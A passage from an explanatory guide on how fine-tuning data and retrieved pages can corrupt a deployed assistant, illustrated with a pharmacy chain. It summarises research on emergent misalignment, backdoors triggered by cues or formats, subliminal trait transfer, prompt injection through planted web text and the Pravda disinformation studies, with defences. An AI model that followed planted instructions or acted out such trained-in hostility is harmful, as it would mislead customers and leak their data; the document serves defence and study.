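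Emergent misalignment also differs from the weakened refusals that other kinds of fine-tuning cause. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not give the same hostile answers to innocent questions. A builder who checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment. In another version of the experiment, the models had a backdoor, so the misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a particular cue.

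#### Other models and other data

Weaker models hardly showed the behaviour, while GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Turner and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by fine-tuning open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice (the worrying case for a pharmacy), risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Even LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause misalignment.

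One early guess was that the safety training of commercial assistants makes them prone to the effect, perhaps by teaching them a sharp contrast between good and bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters on the same code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put each question inside a small web application. It still gave misaligned answers, at a higher rate than the version with safety training. They warn against relying much on the exact rates, because a hostile message inside a program can count both as insecure code and as a misaligned answer.

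The form of a question strongly affects how misaligned a model's answers are. When the researchers told the models to answer in a programming format, those trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had seemed fine before. The researchers also trained a model on number lists written by a copy of GPT-4o that had been instructed to be evil, leaving those instructions out of the training data. This model was most misaligned when a question had the same structure as the training examples.

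Stopping the training early doesn't solve the problem. In a Qwen model, misaligned answers started becoming more likely after about 40 updates, while the model was still getting better at the coding task. A developer who stopped then would have a model that had only partly learned the task.

### Harmless examples with strange effects

A careful reviewer might catch the bad examples in these experiments because they are recognisably bad. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that would be harder to spot. In each one, the assistant was asked to name a bird and gave a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were still the nineteenth century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

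Training on old German names for cities that are now in Poland or Czechia had a similar effect, and the model answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes became partisan on political questions about Israel. A pharmacy that trained its assistant on product names from a 1985 catalogue might accidentally teach it to give medical advice from 1985 too, though nobody has tested that.

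The researchers also showed how someone could use the effect on purpose. They wrote 90 facts about a person's tastes and life that together matched Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless and none was unique to him, so a reviewer who read them separately would have found nothing to object to. A model fine-tuned on them adopted Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. In a further test, the researchers gave these examples a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved ones, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved normally unless a prompt used the format.

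In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained neither the cue nor the bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on the good intentions of the machine that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the later *Terminator* films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of his character in that film. It had presumably learned the connection from pretraining text. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor.

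Betley, Cocola and colleagues did not try to get their training data past a real company's checks, and they tested no defences. They repeated only some of the experiments on open models. They don't offer a way to predict which datasets will change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and they suspect that a general theory will be hard to find.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Reading the examples helps even less when a model wrote them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls to other animals write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also passed through data that seemed harmless. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), reports that students picked up the trait even though the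 training data contained only number sequences.

Cloud and colleagues found that this works only when teacher and student share the same base model. That requirement would be strange if the numbers carried a hidden message, because any capable model should be able to read it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model towards some behaviour when someone adds it to the network's internal activity. To find the teacher's vector, they compared its average activity under the instruction to love an animal with its activity under a neutral instruction:

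teacher's vector = average activity with the trait instruction − average activity with a neutral one

The student's vector is the change in average activity that fine-tuning causes. The two vectors became more closely aligned in direction as training went on, but there was almost no such alignment for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

The proposed mechanism goes like this:

1. The instruction to love owls acts on the teacher roughly as if someone had added a vector to its activity.
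2. The vector raises the probability of sentences about owls. It also nudges thousands of unrelated choices, including which digit comes next, in ways that depend on the accidents of that model's parameters.
3. Filtering removes any mention of owls but leaves the nudged digits.
4. Training lowers the student's loss on those digits. Since the student began with the same parameters, adding a similar vector to its own activity is an effective way to do this.
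5. The vector then has its other effect as well, and the student says that it likes owls.

In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different vector with different accidental effects, so training that model on the digits doesn't teach it the preference. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo models. Adding a model's own trait vector helped it predict numbers it had written under that trait, but OLMo's vectors made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse.

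When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Removing the corresponding change from a trained student reduced its preference by more than half, so the vector explains much of the effect, but not all of it. The vector's effect on a model also predicts which traits will pass to a student. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector never made a Qwen model name the animal as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

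The trait passes under narrower conditions than the owl story suggests. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it passed when the researchers trained with LoRA but not when they trained all the parameters. It also needed an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients masked the faint signal, although another team reports that careful tuning makes plain gradient descent work. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge, according to Nature Asia, that a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

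If the pharmacy chain has a model write thousands of example answers, it can reduce this risk by choosing a model from a different family than the assistant's base model. This costs nothing extra if a suitable model is available. It doesn't protect against faults visible in the text, such as wrong doses, which a student model from any family can learn.

### Three explanations for the breadth

Fine-tuning a model on flawed code can lead it to praise tyranny. One explanation is that during pretraining, the model learns to use clues about a text's author to predict the rest of the text. Fine-tuning on bad answers may then move the model towards the sort of author who gives such answers, including that author's opinions on other subjects. Researchers often call the result a persona.

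A rough calculation shows the force of the idea. Suppose that a careful assistant would put a security flaw in 1% of its answers to ordinary programming requests, and a malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, n flawed answers change the odds between them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (0.50 / 0.01)^n

Each example multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 50, so ten examples multiply them by about 10^17, enough to outweigh almost any initial presumption of good character. Suppose instead that the user asks for flawed code for a class. Both kinds of author would supply it, say, 90% of the time, so the ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 and the odds don't change. This matches the control experiment with GPT-4o.

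But this calculation omits an author who is careful about everything except code, who predicts the training answers just as well as one who is malicious throughout. The ratio between those two is also 1, so no amount of insecure code changes their relative odds from what they were before training. Betley, Cocola and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the birds. They tentatively answer that pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers but none who become one only when asked about birds. Training is not literally Bayesian, and they offer this explanation after the fact.

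A second explanation is that training can reach a broadly harmful solution more easily than a narrow one. In Turner and colleagues' experiments with bad medical advice, a model that was harmful only about medicine needed larger parameter changes than a broadly harmful one to fit the training data equally well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) also argue, as summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), that the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and had more influence on the model's predictions in pretraining. This fits the persona explanation, since a common type of author is presumably easier to reach than a rare one.

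The remaining explanation is that the broad change in behaviour is a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whatever parameters reduce the loss on insecure code, and some of them also affect answers about husbands and dictators. The model doesn't have to imitate a different author for this to happen. This is plausible, because every training step also affects the model's output on similar examples, but it doesn't explain why the other answers become so nasty.

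#### Evidence from similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 questions from real conversations with chatbots and measured how close each was to the training data, using the model's activity before any fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. That figure somewhat overstates the link, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. Even so, a model that had simply become evil would not show this pattern.

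Format mattered as much here as in the earlier experiments. The same content produced about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice. When the researchers instructed ordinary models to act evil, harm no longer fell consistently with distance. They take this as proof that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona.

That last step goes too far. The result rules out a complete switch to a villain who behaves the same everywhere, but not a persona that fine-tuning ties more strongly to some kinds of question than to others. An instruction in the prompt also may not have the same effect as a change in the parameters. Li, Dai and colleagues do make a strong case against a single universal "misalignment direction" in the network. When they took such a direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice,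 the copy's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf tried to test the explanations by looking for a persona before any bad training. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter assistant model that represents each token as 5,120 numbers in every layer. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the numbers representing them had to come from the description of the speaker.

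Nadaf extracted the few directions in which the activity differed most across many such pairs. Directions from four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would. They were also mostly distinct from the directions for formal and casual style. Nadaf calls the set of all combinations of these directions a persona subspace.

The main experiment removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If a is the activity and u is a direction of length 1, removal means

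new activity = a − (a · u) u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then a · u is 3 and the new activity is (0, 4). The part along u is gone and the rest is unchanged. During training, the model can't use that direction to fit the examples.

| Intervention | When | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed | Throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| The same number of random directions removed | Throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
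| Persona directions added to a model without bad training | During use | Up to 45.4%, depending on the amount added |

Adding a random vector of the same size to the untouched model produced no misalignment. So in this model, the persona directions are necessary for broad misalignment to form and sufficient to cause it. Removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they are less important once it has formed.

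#### What this does to the explanations

The results favour the view that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. Nadaf argues that they support the persona explanation over the view that the behaviour is a by-product of optimisation, but a by-product could also use existing directions. Two further tests distinguish better between the explanations, though their results are less clear than the drop from 27.7% to zero.

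If training supplies evidence about an author, then the same amount of bad data should have more effect when it covers several subjects, because someone who is reckless about medicine, money, sports and code is probably reckless in general. Nadaf kept the total at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over one subject or four. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects and 15.4% on average after training on one, but chance could explain the gap. A more sensitive measure, the change in the probability of fixed misaligned answers, showed an extra effect from training on four subjects, but the effect reversed when Nadaf also counted the change in the probability of good answers.

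The other test compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as material for the computer security class. On the first update, the insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the educational version did, as the persona explanation predicts, but ordinary friendly chat pushed it more than either. After 375 updates, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version between 4.5% and 8.0%. The contrast that first gave rise to the persona explanation therefore did not appear in this model's free-form answers and, if anything, was reversed.

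Another reason for caution is that this is a preprint by a single researcher about one model trained with LoRA. The intervention that prevented misalignment also eliminated the narrow kind of bad advice that the training was supposed to teach, and the score for giving it fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, rather than a specific cause of misalignment. Nadaf also didn't examine the base model, so it's unclear whether the persona directions come from pretraining or from later training as an assistant.

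Other teams disagree about how common the effect is. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the effect's breadth as still contested. The most reasonable reading for now combines parts of all three explanations: models contain shared directions for a speaker's character, training can reach them easily, and there is also a large drift of unknown origin.

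### What predicts the effect

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to predict from the training process how a model would behave outside the narrow data, mostly using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The simplest predictor was the loss. Models that had learned the narrow data better, and so had a lower loss, behaved worse on other questions. Across training runs on risky financial advice, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions designed to bring out harmful answers, and 0.51 on 200 everyday ones.

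They then looked for a way of training that would teach the narrow data equally well with less damage elsewhere. They tried step sizes that fell smoothly, restarted, or went up and down in cycles. Sometimes one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than another, but on the larger sets of questions the advantage was never more than about 4 points out of 100. This agrees with the view that the broad solution is the easy one to reach. However, they tested only one model and one dataset, and changing something other than the step size might still work.

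The model's activity on a question before fine-tuning also helped to predict its answer afterwards, accounting for 20% to 50% of the differences between questions. Questions whose activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts changed in more similar ways. These findings agree with the distances that Li, Dai and colleagues measured, but both are correlational, so they don't prove that closeness causes the harm.

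Most datasets in this field contain text that another model wrote, so subliminal learning might have contributed to the results. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions that people had answered. They trained one model on the answers readers had rated lowest and another on those rated highest. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones caused some too. Even a pharmacy that trains a model only on good answers should therefore test it for unexpected changes.

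### What a builder can do

#### Test broadly, before and after

The most useful precaution is to add a wide range of unrelated questions to the before-and-after tests for forgetting and lost refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes a test of this kind, which measures changes in eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, along with ability, coherence and refusals. It compares each suspect dataset with a harmless one of the same form, because any fine-tuning changes a model a little. The pharmacy could train a second copy of its model on the same customer questions, with answers that a pharmacist has corrected, and see whether the two copies differ. That would roughly double the cost of training and testing.

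The questions should cover subjects such as money, relationships and the law, and some should have the same form as the training data, since misalignment is strongest there. Their wording should also vary. When Li, Dai and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harm score could change completely. Scores for versions of the same question had an average range of 50 to 75 points out of 100. A handful of questions is too few, because if 6% of answers are misaligned, ten questions asked once each will produce no misaligned answers 54% of the time.

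#### Give bad examples a context

Sometimes a builder needs to train a model on bad examples. The pharmacy chain, for instance, might want a model that writes wrong medical answers to test whether its gate catches them. It should train a separate copy for this and never let customers use it. It should also state the purpose in each training request, for instance by asking for a wrong answer to test a safety filter. Stating such a purpose prevented broad misalignment in GPT-4o but made no visible difference in Nadaf's smaller model, so it doesn't replace testing. Adding the purpose takes little work, but it has to make a wrong answer the appropriate response to the request. A vague note that the data is for research may not be enough.

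Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to data whose faults the builder can't remove. The builder puts an instruction such as "give careless advice" before the examples during training, then leaves it out when the assistant is in use. The instruction explains the careless answers, so they are weaker evidence that the assistant itself is careless. Nadaf found that with a framing like this, the first training update pushed the model less towards misaligned answers. Scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of this effect. But Nadaf didn't complete training this way, so the result is limited evidence of how the finished assistant would behave.

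Even if this works, it has drawbacks. A model that has learned to be careless on instruction may also be careless when a customer's message resembles the instruction. The builder also has to know what to warn against, which, as Betley, Cocola and colleagues point out, is hard when the effect is unexpected. For example, someone training a model on bird names would not think to add "answer as if it were the nineteenth century".

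#### Mix in good examples

Diluting bad data with good helps more against broad misalignment than against a backdoor. Betley and colleagues describe experiments by a team at OpenAI in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before broad misalignment appeared. The same team found that further training on a fairly small number of good examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when those examples came from a different subject. A few careless chats among thousands of sound ones are therefore unlikely to corrupt the general character of the pharmacy chain's assistant, though they can still teach it the wrong dose.

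The protection fails if something sets the bad examples apart. The model trained on the facts about Hitler still adopted the persona when 97% of its data was good, but only on prompts in a certain format. Chat logs could contain such a marker by accident. If all the careless advice came from one branch, and that branch opened every chat with the same greeting, the assistant might learn to be careless after that greeting. The chain should make the format uniform before training and include each branch's greeting in its tests. The good examples should also cover the same kinds of questions as the doubtful ones, or the model can tell the two groups apart by subject.

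#### Change the network directly

Developers with access to a model's activity can try to suppress a persona, as in Nadaf's main experiment, but so far this is a research tool. The version that fully suppressed the misalignment also destroyed the trained behaviour. A milder version prevented training from changing certain combinations of parameters. It lowered misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9% and removed most of the model's ability to portray a harmful character on request. Three attempts to edit the parameters after training also failed. In one of them, the same small push brought out the misalignment in both the edited and unedited models.

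Pushing a model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, can make misalignment worse. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 51% in a model with 7 billion parameters, possibly because training compensated for the push. A company that buys fine-tuning as a service usually can't do any of this.

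## Documents and web pages read during use

Opening hours and delivery charges change too often to train into a model, so the pharmacy's assistant looks them up. When a customer asks a question, a search program picks a few matching passages from a collection of documents or the web and adds them to the model's input. Developers call this retrieval. It keeps answers up to date, and staff can correct a mistake by editing a page instead of training the model again. But the model then answers from text other people wrote, which may contain instructions that it wrongly follows or false statements that it repeats.

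### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a customer wants to collect a prescription on a Sunday. The model's input might contain these parts:

| Part of the input | Who wrote it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The pharmacy chain | Answer questions about hours, prescriptions and deliveries. Pass medical questions to a pharmacist. |
| Question | The customer | Can I collect my prescription from Harbour Street on Sunday? |
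| Retrieved page | The branch manager | Harbour Street is open on Sundays from 10 to 4. Bring your order number. Ring the bell if nobody is at the counter. |

Software joins the parts into a single sequence, with special tokens marking where each begins, and the network computes the probability of the next token from the whole sequence. In an ordinary program, developers could write a rule that only the system prompt has authority, but a language model contains no such rule. It learned from fine-tuning examples that text after one marker usually determines how to answer, while text after another usually supplies material for the answer. This tendency is strong but can fail on inputs that differ from the examples.

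The branch page contains two instructions, about the order number and the bell, which the assistant should pass on to the customer rather than carry out. It can't ignore every instruction in a document, because patient leaflets consist largely of instructions. If someone added a sentence to the page asking AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of vitamins, it would look much like the sentence about the bell. To treat the two differently, the model has to work out who each sentence is meant for and whether its writer has any right to direct the assistant.

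If the assistant recommends the vitamins, the added sentence has worked as a prompt injection. The consequences can be much worse when an assistant has access to private data or equipment. The US trade site ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which researchers used this technique to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to hijack a smart home system.

These prompt injections need a different repair from data poisoning, though ExecutiveGov lists them under that heading. A developer has to retrain a poisoned model because the poisoned data changed its parameters. A prompt injection affects only sessions in which the model reads the text, so deleting the page ends it. A popular page can still affect thousands of sessions before anyone notices. The injected text also becomes training data if a developer later trains a model on that page or on saved conversations that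 quote it.

### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full privileges. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes something similar for models. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual order as the system prompt first, then the user, then tool output, which normally includes retrieved pages.

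Developers teach the model this order by fine-tuning. A training example might contain the pharmacy layout with the sentence about vitamins added, paired with an answer that gives only the Sunday hours. Other examples must show the model following harmless requests from lower-ranked sources, such as a customer who asks for an answer in Polish. Without those, it might learn to ignore customers too.

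Training only makes the assistant less likely to follow instructions in a retrieved page. It doesn't enforce a rule the way an operating system enforces access rules, and determined attackers still get past it. Suppose training cuts the chance that the assistant follows the sentence about vitamins from 40% to 1%. If 5,000 customers a month ask questions that retrieve the page, about 50 of them will still get the recommendation.

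Sometimes models even reverse the ranking. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports some cases and offers a tentative explanation. In training, search results and program output are usually more reliable about the world than the user or the model's own memory. A model that learns to trust tool output for facts may also come to trust it for instructions. If so, developers need more training examples with hostile tool output, and better ways to mark text as reliable for one purpose but not another. The researchers also found that simple prompt changes protected some models on some tasks, but they doubt that every engineer should have to work out the right wording for each application.

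### Restricting what the assistant can do

A builder can also limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can do after it reads untrusted text. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so it holds even when the model follows a planted instruction.

The simplest version takes away permissions. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can look up customer records, read manufacturers' websites and send emails. An instruction planted on one of those websites could make it email a customer's prescription to a stranger. If the software blocks records and email as soon as the assistant opens an outside page, the page can't cause that leak. The software also has to block outside pages once the assistant has looked up a record, because the assistant could leak the record through the next page it opens.

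A stricter design uses two copies of the model. One reads the page but has no tools, and it can return only a value of a fixed type, such as a time of day. The other has the tools but never receives the page's text. A field that accepts only times can't hold an instruction to send an email, but it can't hold useful remarks either, so a customer might not learn that the branch is using its side door this week.

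Alternatively, the assistant can plan its steps from the customer's request alone, before it reads anything else, and the software then allows only those steps. This works for "check whether my delivery is late and text me the new date", because the document supplies only a date, but not for "read this letter from my surgery and do what it asks", because the steps depend on the letter.

All these designs make an assistant less flexible, and they don't check facts. For example, a field that accepts only times will still accept a wrong opening time.

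### Planted passages in a collection

A false passage can have a large effect on a retrieval system because the model reads only a few passages from the collection. The search program typically converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. If it picks five passages from a collection of 100,000 and three of them are planted, most of the passages the model reads are planted.

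share of the collection = 3 / 100,000 = 0.003%

share of what the model reads = 3 / 5 = 60%

Adding 900,000 more passages on other subjects would cut the first figure to 0.0003% and leave the second at 60%. Adding three accurate passages on the same subject would help much more if they matched the question better than the planted ones, because they would push all three planted passages out of the top five. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends mainly on how much good text exists on that exact question, and one planted passage may be enough if nobody else has written about it.

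DuckDuckGo's false summary about Donald Trump's death arose in this way. The same weakness lies behind a longer argument about Russian propaganda.

### The Pravda network

Pravda, Russian for "truth", is a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. It published around 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet most of its pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Because so much output reaches so few readers, some researchers suspect that its operators are writing for chatbots, a practice these researchers call LLM grooming.

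NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. It put each story to the chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question and as a request from someone with bad intentions. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media puts the total at 450 answers, 56 of which linked directly to Pravda stories.

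Half a year later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, eight times each. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

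| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each asked in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies' results are much closer for links than for false claims. NewsGuard's use of leading and malicious questions probably explains part of the gap in false claims. If the innocent third of its questions produced only 5% false answers, the other two thirds would have to average about 48% to reach the overall rate, which is possible. The choice of chatbots and stories may explain the rest.

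Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged. The first criticism is fair. The third is hard to reconcile with the breakdown above, which counts flagged claims separately, though outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users do ask leading or malicious questions. It also points out that chatbots change, and that it tests claims in the month they are spreading. That defence suits its monthly audits better than this one, which included stories going back to April 2022.

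#### Grooming or a lack of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that made it up. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and questions about the three well-known claims produced none. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions.

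The pattern fits their explanation, but it depends on very few questions. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that all 34 links came from five combinations of question and chatbot. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of them and Grok-2 gave six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. A lack of other sources may explain why Copilot linked to Pravda, but it explains Gemini's wrong answers less well. The researchers couldn't rule out invented facts.

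Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through so many fringe sites that they fill the search results. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps in coverage, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject. But an operator who publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without trying to, so intent matters less to the reader than the researchers' contrast suggests.

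A working link shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, but not that the page was in the training data or changed the model's parameters. To test whether the model learned from the page, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off. Even then, an incorrect "yes" could be a guess rather than something the model learned.

### Studies from 2026

Newer chatbots do fairly well on false stories that other media have covered. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard on 30 questions built from recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than search engines but still disputed the claims in most cases.

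Models do far worse when mainstream coverage is scarce. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested them on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Mistral was also inconsistent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, it sometimes found no evidence, sometimes repeated the claim with a warning and sometimes stated it as fact.

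Demos, a British think tank, got intermediate results when it tested five models on 50 claims from a single sanctioned outlet that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers rejected the claims in some way, 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, so the figures may not describe what ChatGPT users see.

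In the largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, who work at a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four AI search assistants. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so a lack of other sources does not seem to fully explain them.

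But only 44 of the 4,531 involved Pravda, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The rest came mostly from sources that don't hide their origin, such as the Russian foreign ministry and the state news agency Sputnik, and the answers were generally factual. The two accounts can both be right, because gaps in coverage bring up obscure sites like Pravda, while searches in Russian bring up state media, which are prominent in that language.

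The centre's director said in September 2026 that someone had most likely poisoned the models on the subject of the election, the Latvian news site bb.lv reported in *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). He cited a test of more than 50 questions and said that a similar test in another country had not shown the same result. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues instead mainly blame the way assistants select sources, because they found no increase before the election and a rate of 20.9% for Russian-language answers about the Swedish election.

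Nobody has good figures on how many people read such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. This figure combines surveys, search trends and other rough estimates, so it could be far from the true number.

### The operator's choices

#### Which sources to admit

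The pharmacy chain should first decide what the assistant can retrieve, because a passage that never reaches the model can't mislead it. Blocking bad sites is a weaker approach. When GDI blocked 191 sites in a test of Claude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was about the same, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. Publishers can also move to other platforms. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 and began using the network's social media posts. Alyukov and colleagues still recorded Copilot linking to Pravda sites that April, so it seems not to have stopped using them completely.

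The pharmacy's assistant needs only a few hundred pages, whereas a general chatbot has to search widely. The pharmacy can therefore restrict the assistant to the chain's own branch pages and approved leaflets, and exclude even customer reviews on the chain's site. It should limit who can edit those pages. It should also delete old versions, because outdated details such as last year's opening hours are more likely to cause errors than an attacker is.

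It should also look for gaps. If no page gives Mill Lane's Sunday hours, the search program may return Harbour Street's, and the model may use those instead. The search program can require pages to match the query closely enough and, if none do, add a note to the model's input saying that it found nothing suitable. Alyukov and colleagues similarly suggest that search engines could warn a chatbot when a query hits a data void.

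#### What the model may do with them

Next, the chain should decide what the assistant can do after reading. If it only answers questions about hours, it needs no access to customer records. If it also tracks deliveries, ordinary software should check the customer's identity and fetch only that customer's order, so that text in a document cannot cause the model to retrieve someone else's. The assistant should never change an order because of something it read on an outside page. These limits take some programming and rule out a few conveniences, but those drawbacks are minor compared with a leaked prescription.

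#### When to show the source

The assistant should show its source whenever a customer might act on a fact that can change or could cause harm if wrong. It should name the source and its date in the text of the answer, because a link alone is easy to overlook. In the Latvian study, only 42 of 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state media named the outlet in the text. If the pharmacy's assistant writes "according to the Harbour Street page, updated on 2 October", a customer can notice that the page is old.

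Showing sources has limits, since chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers, as Alyukov and colleagues note. In GDI's test, one of Claude's two ways of searching produced no citations, so the links didn't cover everything it had used. The chain should therefore keep its own record of the passages behind each answer. Listing two sources side by side can also mislead. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting its claim, ten presented the matter as one of conflicting reports. If a branch page and an old directory list different Sunday hours, the assistant should follow the branch page, and the chain has to include that instruction in the system prompt.

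#### When to ask a person

The assistant should pass some requests to staff whatever it finds, including medical questions, which the gate on its scope should already catch, and any action that is hard to undo, such as cancelling a prescription. Staff should also decide when two approved pages conflict or when the only relevant passage comes from outside the chain. They need to see the passage itself as well as the assistant's summary, since a summary of a false page can sound more convincing than the page. If staff get so many of these requests that they start approving them without reading, the chain should admit fewer sources or give the assistant fewer powers.

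## Testing a model before relying on it

Someone at the pharmacy chain has to approve the assistant before customers use it, and that person probably didn't train the model it runs on. No available test can show that a model has no backdoor. The approver can still find out where each part came from, measure how often the assistant fails on ordinary requests, and look for signs of tampering inside the network. The chain should decide what to let the assistant do based on the doubts that remain.

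### Establishing where the model came from

The approver should start by listing the assistant's parts, including the base model, the fine-tuning data and any adapters (small files of extra weights, such as those LoRA produces). The list should record who made each part, where the chain got it, and its version and date.

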